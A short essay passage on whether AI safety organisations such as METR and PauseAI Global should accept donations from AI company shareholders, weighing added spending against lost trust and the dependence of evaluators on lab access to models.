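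Money also helps a group less if people stop trusting it. Suppose a group could spend $1 million a year without shareholders' donations or $2.5 million with them, and its influence is proportional to its spending. Taking the money then increases its influence as long as people still give its work more than 40% of the weight they gave it before.

Refusing donations doesn't make a group fully independent. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out that evaluators such as METR still need AI companies to let them test unreleased models, and that no law requires the companies to do so. An evaluator that takes no money from Anthropic's shareholders could still hesitate to publish something if it might lose access as a result.

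How much a group loses by accepting money from AI shares depends on the work it does. People rely on METR's judgement partly because they cannot repeat its tests, so even a suspicion of bias could ruin much of its work. PauseAI Global argues for a policy that would cost its donors money, and anyone can examine its arguments, so it has much less reason to turn down a $1.5 million grant, as long as it could survive losing it.
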